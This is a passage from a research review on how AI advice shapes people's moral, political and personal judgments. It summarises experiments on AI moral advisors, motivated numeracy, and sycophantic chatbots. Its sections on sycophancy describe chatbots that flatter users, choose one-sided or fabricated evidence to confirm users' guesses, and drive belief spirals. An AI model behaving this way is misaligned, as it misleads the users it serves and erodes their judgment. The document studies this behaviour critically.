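AdviceAI then gave both groups a competent paragraph about the laptop or a used car, and its earlier performance made no detectable difference to how much the advice swayed them. Selfish and altruistic advice pushed answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the helpful version and about 29 points apart among those who had used the useless one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers had picked these two dilemmas because advice on them worked in the first study, so the effect of advice on an average dilemma is probably smaller.

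The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the advice. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read the recommendation with sensible reasons, a second read it with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third read it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. Adding sensible reasons did not make the recommendation significantly more persuasive than giving none. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, so the reasons may have had a small effect that the study was too small to confirm. Most participants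 said the advice had not affected their answers.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found much the same in *Justification optional* (2026), an experiment with 1,269 people and a single trolley-type dilemma. People accepted advice with an ethical justification no more readily than advice without one, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or from a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. That would fit Tamura and colleagues' finding that people who were unsure or found the question hard yielded to advice more often.

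### Chatbots with a moral outlook

A single paragraph of advice can change a person's answer to one moral question. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer exchanges could change how people approach moral questions in general. The study used two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, treating some acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other was utilitarian, favouring whatever produced the most well-being overall.

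The experiment used twenty dilemmas about harmful acts to measure the change. In ten, the harm would bring a large benefit, so duty and utility conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either view. Let C be the share of non-conflicting cases in which a person rejects the harm, and I the share of conflicting cases in which she does. Her utilitarian score is U = C − I, and her duty score is D = I / (1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten non-conflicting cases and six of the ten conflicting ones has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a duty score of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The scores are separate because a person can come to care more about duties without caring less about outcomes.

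In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, users of the duty-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duty than users of the utilitarian one, and users of the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utility. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their previous answers.

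The second experiment partly meets this objection because it ended with new questions. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated eleven proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination, firearm restrictions and tougher interrogation of terrorists. The duty-based chatbot raised duty scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with people who had used no chatbot. People with higher duty scores tended to support ten of the policies less and to be less willing to vote for each of the eleven. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores, but this had no significant effect on policy views.

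Lyu and colleagues had expected this pattern because, they argue, people who focus on duties worry about taking part in a wrong and therefore prefer to leave existing policies alone. The evidence that duty scores affected policy views is weaker than the evidence that the chatbots changed the scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the scores. People with high scores may have differed in other ways that also affected their policy views. The results also do not show that either group judged the policies better. Ordinary chatbots might also make their users more attached to the status quo if they lean towards inaction, as Cheung and colleagues found, but this experiment did not test that.

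### Conflicting advice from a familiar advisor

Most of these participants had only just met their advisor. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), by contrast, 62 US military cadets spent three months working in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant before facing a single wartime dilemma. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers.

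The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers: 49 percent of those with a robot assistant and 48 percent of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen of them returned to their original answers. Across the whole group, cadets chose to protect civilians slightly more in their final answers than in their original ones.

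The cadets rarely said they were just following the assistant. After the first recommendation, 49 percent cited the number of lives saved, but this fell to 22 percent after the second, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 percent. They may have been weighing each argument as it came, or justifying a change that the recommendation had already produced. All of them received the advice in the same order, and the second recommendation was closer to most cadets' initial views, so their move back toward those views may reflect what they already believed more than the strength of the second argument. Every cadet also received advice, so it is unclear how much their answers would have drifted without it.

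### Trust and influence

People's stated trust in an AI advisor is a poor guide to its influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), Claessens and colleagues studied 6,896 people in twelve countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but still adjusted their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four earlier studies with 2,604 people. These also found distrust of AI advisors, and of utilitarian advisors whether human or artificial.

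Some of the distrust fades once people see the advice. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, 72.6 percent of those who saw only the dilemma preferred a human expert. Among those who saw both the human's and the AI's advice, 53.2 percent preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3 percent when they were not. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the others said which advice was more useful.

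In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), participants read moral judgments written by people or by older GPT-3.5 models and guessed the source. They agreed less often with judgments they believed came from AI. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the source makes little difference, because participants may have attributed judgments they disliked to a machine. Landes and colleagues assigned the source labels at random, so their study is better evidence of a label's effect.

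An AI advisor's reasons may matter more when people choose the advisor than when they respond to its advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a values questionnaire to tailor three AI advisors to each of 121 participants. The most popular advisor, with 40 percent of choices, argued from the participant's values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. This suggests that people don't only want an advisor to confirm their decision. However, the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants might already have preferred the option this advisor recommended. The study also didn't measure whether the advisors' reasons changed participants' minds.

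### Deference, a plausibility check or reasoning

Landes and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people accept a recommendation because the AI made it, unless something in the answer looks obviously wrong. This explains why a recommendation without reasons worked, why absurd reasons failed, and why the advisor's record did not matter. It is probably the best single explanation of the three studies, but people may also have been reasoning for themselves. It is easy to see why a person might want an extra $100 for a laptop, so a recommendation alone could prompt people to think of the reason.

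The explanations make different predictions, which a better experiment could test:

| Change to the advice or test | Pure deference | Plausibility check | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | Still persuades | Still persuades | Persuades only if people think of reasons themselves |
| Absurd reasons | Still persuades | Stops persuading | Stops persuading |
| Subtly flawed reasons | Still persuades | Still persuades | Persuades less than sound reasons |
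| Sound reasons people had not considered | No extra effect | No extra effect | Persuades more |
| Recommendation revealed to be random | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect of sound reasons remains |
| New case without the advisor | No consistent change | No consistent change | People apply the reasons where they fit |

The three studies cover the first two rows. Lyu and colleagues' policy questions come closest to covering the last row, but a general reluctance to approve anything harmful could produce the same result without any understanding of the arguments.

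To test the rest, an experiment could start by asking participants about the laptop. Some would then answer again without advice, to show how much answers change on their own. Others would get a recommendation with familiar, new or subtly flawed reasons, and another group would get the same considerations without a recommendation. Half of those who received a recommendation would learn that a coin toss had decided which side it took. They would learn this before answering again, because people who have already given a new answer may defend it out of pride.

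A week later, everyone would judge two new cases without help. In one, a woman has promised her bicycle to a neighbour and then gets a better offer. In the other, the neighbour has already told her he no longer wants it. Someone who had understood why the promise to the uncle mattered should see that the woman's promise binds her only in the first case. Someone who had only picked up a habit of choosing the generous-sounding option might treat the two cases alike.

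## Whether reasoning skill and AI help reduce motivated reasoning

A voter who looks for flaws only in the studies she dislikes might stop if she reasoned better, or she might just get better at finding flaws in them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested both possibilities with a small table of invented numbers.

### The skin-cream table

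Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They saw the four counts below, but not the percentages, and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 25.2% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 16.4% |

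The data are evidence against the cream, because a quarter of the people who used it got worse, compared with a sixth of those who did not. Two shortcuts lead to the opposite conclusion. One is to look only at the people who used the cream, far more of whom got better than got worse (223 against 75). The other is to compare how many people got better with the cream and without it (223 against 107), which ignores that the group using the cream was much larger.

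Other participants saw the same numbers in a table comparing cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

The 1,111 American participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning the ability to work with numbers and the habit of doing so carefully. Fifty-nine percent of participants misread the table. Numeracy helped a great deal when the table was about skin cream, where 75 percent of the top-scoring tenth answered correctly, but only 57 percent of that group did so in the gun versions.

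Politics accounted for much of the difference in who read the gun data correctly. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to reach it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. Political division was therefore greatest among the most numerate people, a pattern known as motivated numeracy.

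Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that people are more likely to check the numbers when the obvious answer conflicts with their politics. Suppose crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75. At a glance, the ban seems to work. A liberal Democrat who expected this may stop there, while a conservative Republican has a reason to look again. If he is good with numbers, he will find that cities with a ban did worse than cities without one. If he isn't, he may look just as hard and miss it. When the headings are swapped, so that the ban seems to fail, the Democrat is the one who looks again. They add that this can make sense for each individual, because one person's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends over it.

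### What the replications found

Most later studies did not find that numeracy deepens political division. If the effect is real, better education could make division worse, and so could a tool that made everyone better at calculating. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people favoured results that suited them, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 people with tables about masks, lockdowns and similar topics, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. Persson and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2021 with 3,000 people and found no general link between numeracy and political division. One Australian study did replicate the effect.

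Kahan and Peters responded to early failed replications by suggesting that the samples might have been too small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore used a random sample of 2,355 Americans from a panel that one of the original authors had agreed was representative enough. Participants saw the original study's numbers presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

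People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, whether the answer suited their politics made a difference of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, though chance could explain the contrast.

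This is better evidence than the original study's, because the sample was twice as large and the topics were more varied. It suggests that people's politics bias how they read data, and that skill is worth having because it reduces errors overall, even though it leaves the bias roughly unchanged.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 people beforehand what they expected gun control or a new skin cream to do. Political identity did not produce motivated numeracy, but prior opinion did, even for the skin cream. Opinions about a skin cream rarely affect friendships, so a wish to stay loyal to a group can't fully explain the effect. The result is uncertain, though, because Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same interaction between numeracy and prior beliefs and did not find it. In two of Yu and Opfer's four versions,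 the more numerate participants also did worse, which is odd for a test that rewards calculation.

### Bias or different starting beliefs

People on opposite sides of politics usually differ in what they have read and heard as well as in what they want to be true. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that changing a study's conclusion to suit or offend a participant's politics also changes how well it fits the participant's existing beliefs. If people then treat the two versions differently, the cause could be either their political preferences or their existing beliefs.

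Prior beliefs alone can justify checking some studies more carefully than others. Suppose a man is 90 percent sure that handgun bans reduce crime. He thinks that four studies in five are reliable and always find the truth, and that the rest are no better than a coin toss. If a new study finds that a ban reduced crime, he should become 88 percent confident that the study is reliable. If it finds the opposite, his confidence in it should fall to 44 percent. He would be right to check the study more carefully if it contradicted his belief, even if he didn't care which answer was true.

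In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan argues that experiments of this type can separate political motives from truth-seeking. He relies on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, which multiplies the old odds by the weight of the evidence to get the new odds. On his view, a truth-seeker's old odds should not affect that weight. The man's case shows that they can affect it when he isn't sure how reliable the evidence is. Still, Kahan and colleagues asked what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. Prior beliefs might justify checking one table more closely than another, but they don't make a misreading correct.

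Another way to avoid the problem is to give people evidence whose proper weight is known. In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political claims were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be right two times in three. Someone who was 60 percent sure of a claim and then saw TRUE should have moved to 75 percent. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to these ideal answers, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. But a single word gives skilled reasoners no argument to pick apart, so this test may miss bias in how they judge detailed arguments.

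Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used more natural material, drawn from real US ballot propositions. Their test depends on the order in which people receive evidence. If someone weighs evidence fairly, the order should not affect her final view. But if she first learns something that makes her want a particular answer, she may interpret later evidence differently.

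In the first experiment, participants learned which party's supporters backed a proposition, either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The endorsements strongly influenced them, but the order made no difference. In the second, the researchers told participants to argue for or against a proposition. Those arguing in favour were more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it, by about 7 percent if they learned their side only after reading the information and by nearly 12 percent if they knew it from the start. Having to argue a side seems to bias people more than belonging to a party does. If so, a chatbot may do the most harm to people who consult it to win an argument.

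### Philosophers and ethics students

Reasoning skill does not seem to protect moral judgments from the order in which cases are presented, even among professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics several moral dilemmas, including trolley cases, in different orders. The order affected all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also affected whether the philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles, such as the view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Some of them apparently chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced.

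In a 2015 follow-up, the same researchers had some participants pause and consider other versions of the cases. This did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas were no less susceptible. Order effects are a failure of consistency rather than motivated reasoning, since participants have no stake in which trolley case comes first, but people with years of training in spotting inconsistency still showed them.

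Moral argument can nevertheless change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion section. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. In campus food receipts for 495 of the students, the share of meal-sized purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

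This is unusually good evidence because it comes from what students bought rather than what they said they bought. It also partly answers the worry that people who learn what is right won't act on it. But it doesn't show that the students became better judges. A one-sided class on some other topic might have changed their behaviour just as much, and whether the change was an improvement depends on whether the argument about meat is sound.

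The research on philosophers also tested skills they already had, while many of the students in the other line of research were probably meeting an argument they had never seriously considered. Perhaps encountering a new consideration improves moral judgment more than becoming better at reasoning about familiar ones. An AI assistant can both raise new considerations and help people reason about familiar ones, so it matters a great deal which considerations it raises.

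### An assistant that starts from the user's guess

AI could probably help people with the skin-cream table, since simpler aids already do. When Yu and Opfer drew each row as a shaded line, 56 percent of participants read the data correctly, compared with 43 percent of those who saw a table. The lines helped about equally whether the data were about guns or skin cream. In a conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found that people's political bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of a numerical problem. A chatbot that did the division for people should help at least as much.

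Outside an experiment, however, the user doesn't get one complete table. The assistant chooses the evidence, possibly based on what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this would affect a perfectly rational user.

Suppose the user is trying to discover a hidden rule. After some initial evidence e, she gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | e). She picks a guess g in line with those probabilities and tells the assistant. An impartial assistant would ignore the guess and show her an example drawn from the true rule. A sycophantic one draws the example d from her guess, so that d appears with probability p(d | g). She takes it for impartial evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

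p(h | e, d) = p(d | h) p(h | e) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′ | e)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible rules h′. To find such users' average final belief, we multiply this result by the probability of each example and sum over all examples. That probability is Σ p(d | g) p(g | e), summed over all possible guesses g, which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves p(d | h) p(h | e), which sums over all examples to p(h | e), so on average users end with the same beliefs they started with.

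For example, suppose 100 users are each 60 percent confident that the rule is "even numbers rising by two". The only alternative they consider is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. One in five triples of even numbers happens to rise by two. Sixty people guess the narrow rule, and the assistant shows them a triple that fits it, such as 8-10-12, which makes them 88 percent confident in it. The other forty guess the broad rule. Eight of them happen to see a triple rising by two and also become 88 percent confident in the narrow rule, while 32 see a triple that rules it out, such as 4-20-10. The average confidence in the narrow rule is still 60 percent. An impartial assistant would have shown about 80 of the 100 people a triple that ruled it out.

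The users who guessed wrong have become more confident because of evidence that could not have shown they were wrong. A second example of the same kind would raise their confidence from 88 to 97 percent. This can happen even if none of them is biased or wants a particular answer. Their only mistake is believing the assistant chose its examples without regard to what they had said.

### The rule-discovery experiment

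Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Most propose triples that fit their current guess. This is often a sensible way to search, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, because every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule.

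In the new version, 557 people saw 2-4-6 and then received two more triples from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. After each triple, they stated their best guess and how confident they were in it, from 0 to 100. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
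|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random triples. They also became more confident, although about 94 percent of them were wrong. Most people in the group that saw random triples were wrong too, but they knew it, so they were better calibrated.

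In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise users warmly, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule, so praise is unlikely to be the main problem. The choice of examples seems to matter more, although users shown triples that contradicted their guesses did not find the rule significantly more often than users shown triples that fitted them (14.1 versus 8.4 percent). Random triples also led more people to quit. Of the people who saw them, 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

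Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. The outcomes were similar, but the cause may have been different. A chatbot asked for even numbers might offer 8-10-12 whatever the user's guess, simply because it is a typical example. That would still mislead users who had guessed "rising by two". Comparing the triples it gave to people with different guesses would settle whether it was responding to those guesses.

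### Belief spirals in ideal reasoners

Batista and Griffiths's user never suspects the assistant. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether suspicion would protect the user. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish things, such as having made a great mathematical discovery, after long conversations with a chatbot.

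Their simulated user starts out 50 percent confident in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she says either "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.

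Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood after hearing twelve more reports for it than against it. A few early reports for the falsehood make her more likely to voice it, which brings more reports for it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many ended in such a spiral. Almost none did when π was 0, but significantly more did even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half the users became convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on the opinion they first voiced. As in Batista and Griffiths's result, their average belief did not move.

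Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the spirals but did not end them, because a sycophantic chatbot can usually find something true that supports a user's false opinion. Each of the two pieces of evidence has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth, so the chance that at least one points the wrong way is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. If the chatbot instead chose a piece at random, that piece would point the wrong way only 40 percent of the time.

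Warning the user also helped. When she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its reports, spirals became much rarer, but they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, she noticed the constant agreement and stopped learning from the reports. With both remedies combined, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot for any π of 0.2 or more. For a warned user, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

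Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because their user has only one source. She reasons perfectly but can't ask a doctor, read a newspaper, or open a new conversation and voice the opposite opinion. A real person reasons less well but can do all of these things, and may be safer as a result. If so, the people most at risk are probably those who have stopped consulting anyone else.

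### Confidence in political opinions

Experiments on real political opinions give mixed support to these models. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, as they also do when such chatbots side with them in personal quarrels. Praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. One-sided facts explained most of the change in attitudes, which fits Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant well.

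*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4. The model was instructed to strengthen each person's view on an issue such as housing or immigration, to weaken it, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident.

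Several explanations could reconcile the two results. People who already feel strongly about immigration have little room to become more confident, and they may have heard most of the arguments for their side before. A chatbot trying to strengthen someone's view may also remind them of the other side, which a chatbot that simply agrees would not do. Testing both kinds of chatbot on the same issues, with the same confidence questions, would show which explanation is right.

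Losing confidence isn't always an improvement either. It was in the number task, because most people were wrong. But GPT-4 had instructions to weaken whatever view a person held, however well supported, so a voter with good reasons for supporting a rent cap could have lost confidence as easily as one who had never thought about it.

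## AI advice on personal conflicts and everyday decisions

Suppose Nora plans a weekend away with four old friends and leaves out a fifth, Beth, because Beth complains a lot. Beth finds out from the photographs and stops answering messages. Nora asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. The chatbot has no information about Beth except what Nora types. Formal models of sycophancy predict that if it sides with Nora, she will become more confident whether or not she is right.

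Two 2026 studies tested how this kind of advice affects people, and their results seem to conflict. One found that flattering chatbots made people more convinced they were right and less willing to reconcile. The other found that a mildly flattering chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations and helped them make fewer mistakes.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, they approved 49 percent more often than people did.

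The researchers tested the models on three sets of material. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved 48 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, they approved 47 percent of the time.

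The last two figures are less alarming than they look. The human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. For the harmful acts, the models' approval rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 statements, so it approved in roughly a tenth of all its replies, which is still a lot for acts such as forgery and deceit.

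Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, arguing that highly rated online comments may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues reply that no single comparison would be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral, and their results held up when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit voters. They concede that nobody knows what a comparison with close friends would show. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

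That concession matters for judging whether Nora is worse off for having asked. She might otherwise have phoned a friend who was on the trip, and that friend would probably have told her that Beth is impossible. But Meng's objection applies only to the comparison between models and people, not to the experiments, in which Cheng and colleagues compared one kind of AI reply with another.

### Flattering replies against critical ones

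The three experiments had 2,405 American participants in all. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each case, while GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or matched the community's judgment. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns.

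Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair things by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table gives the estimated difference between people who got flattering replies and those who got critical ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
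|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller but still substantial when people discussed their own disputes. Compared with users of the critical chatbot, users of the flattering one felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In messages they wrote to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering ones.

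Neither a warm tone nor the label made a detectable difference to either rating. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Flattery had more effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests one way they might influence people. For example, a flattering reply to Nora might mention her need for a restful weekend but not Beth coming across the photographs.

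It is clearer that judgment got worse in the imagined disputes than in the real ones. In the imagined disputes, the community had already found the person to be in the wrong, so anyone who trusts that verdict should count a stronger sense of being right as a mistake. The real disputes had no such verdict. The critical chatbot was set up to disapprove, and would presumably have disapproved of a woman who had stopped inviting a cousin because he bullied her children. If she became more willing to apologise as a result, her judgment would hardly have improved. The live experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change how people see their own conduct, but weaker evidence that the flattered group, rather than the criticised one, ended up mistaken.

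### An ordinary chatbot against no chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people decide differently after talking to an AI than they would have alone. They recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 tasks from an earlier economics study so that no one could accuse them of picking tasks to suit a result. Participants divided money with a stranger, estimated a tax bill, chose investments, or decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Most of the tasks involved real money.

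Each person did ten tasks and began each one by saying which way they were leaning. They then went straight to the decision, talked with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with a chatbot that had one extra instruction, to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. The suggested opening message included the person's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the person's leaning. With the extra instruction, the share was 77 percent.

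Their main outcome is polarization, meaning here the distance between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. In an example with invented numbers, people have $3 and can send some of it to a stranger.

| Average amount sent | No AI | After talking to the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People leaning towards sending a lot | $2.00 | $1.90 | −$0.10 |
| People leaning towards sending little | $1.00 | $1.10 | +$0.10 |
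| Distance between them | $1.00 | $0.80 | −$0.20 |

To compare this with tasks that aren't measured in dollars, the researchers divide by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no AI. If that standard deviation is $0.80, the first group's change is β₁ = −0.10 / 0.80 = −0.125 and the second group's is β₂ = +0.125. The change in polarization is β₁ − β₂ = −0.25 standard deviations. A negative number means the AI brought the two groups closer.

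In the real data, the two changes were −0.113 and +0.103, so the ordinary chatbot reduced polarization by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the distance without AI (about 1.03). The estimated effect was a reduction in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even a marginally significant increase was one in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral tasks did not differ significantly from the others.

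On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot also made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. This is the study's strongest evidence that the advice helped. People also became more confident, but that is weak evidence that they made better decisions. The more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence further but apparently improved accuracy less.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect polarization. Most of them, 82.3 percent, predicted an increase, and only 10 percent predicted a decrease as large as the one the experiment found. However, 84.7 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. The experts seem to have assumed that advice slanted towards a person's leaning must push the person further that way, but even slanted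 advice can contain an objection the person had not thought of.

The size of the effect depends somewhat on how it is measured. Three tasks offered only two options, and a person who has already picked the extreme can only move back. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's confidence in each option, the reduction fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations. They compared this smaller figure with the experts' predictions.

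A shrinking distance also doesn't show that judgment improved. If talking to a chatbot had made a fifth of people choose at random, the distance would also have shrunk by about a fifth. The gain in accuracy counts against this explanation for the tax bill, but there is no such check for a gift to a stranger. The measure would also miss any change that both groups shared. If the chatbot had persuaded everyone to send 50 cents less, polarization would not have changed, even though the drop in giving might be the most important moral effect of the advice.

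### Why both results can be true

The studies used different comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues did not include a group without AI. In their live experiment, users of the critical chatbot rated themselves a little above 4 out of 7 for being in the right, and users of the flattering one a little above 5. With no group without AI to compare against, it is unclear whether flattery raised the ratings, criticism lowered them, or both. The researchers considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

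The studies agree where their comparisons overlap. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change polarization compared with no AI (−0.03 standard deviations), but it left opposed groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. More flattery pushed people towards what they already thought, as it did in the quarrels. The ordinary chatbot also flattered people, but its useful content outweighed the effect of the flattery.

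The subject probably makes a difference too. In many of the set tasks, a chatbot can supply something the person lacks, such as a method for working out the tax. The effect on polarization looked larger among people who had at first misunderstood the instructions, though chance could explain that difference. Nora's chatbot has no such advantage, because all its information about the weekend came from her.

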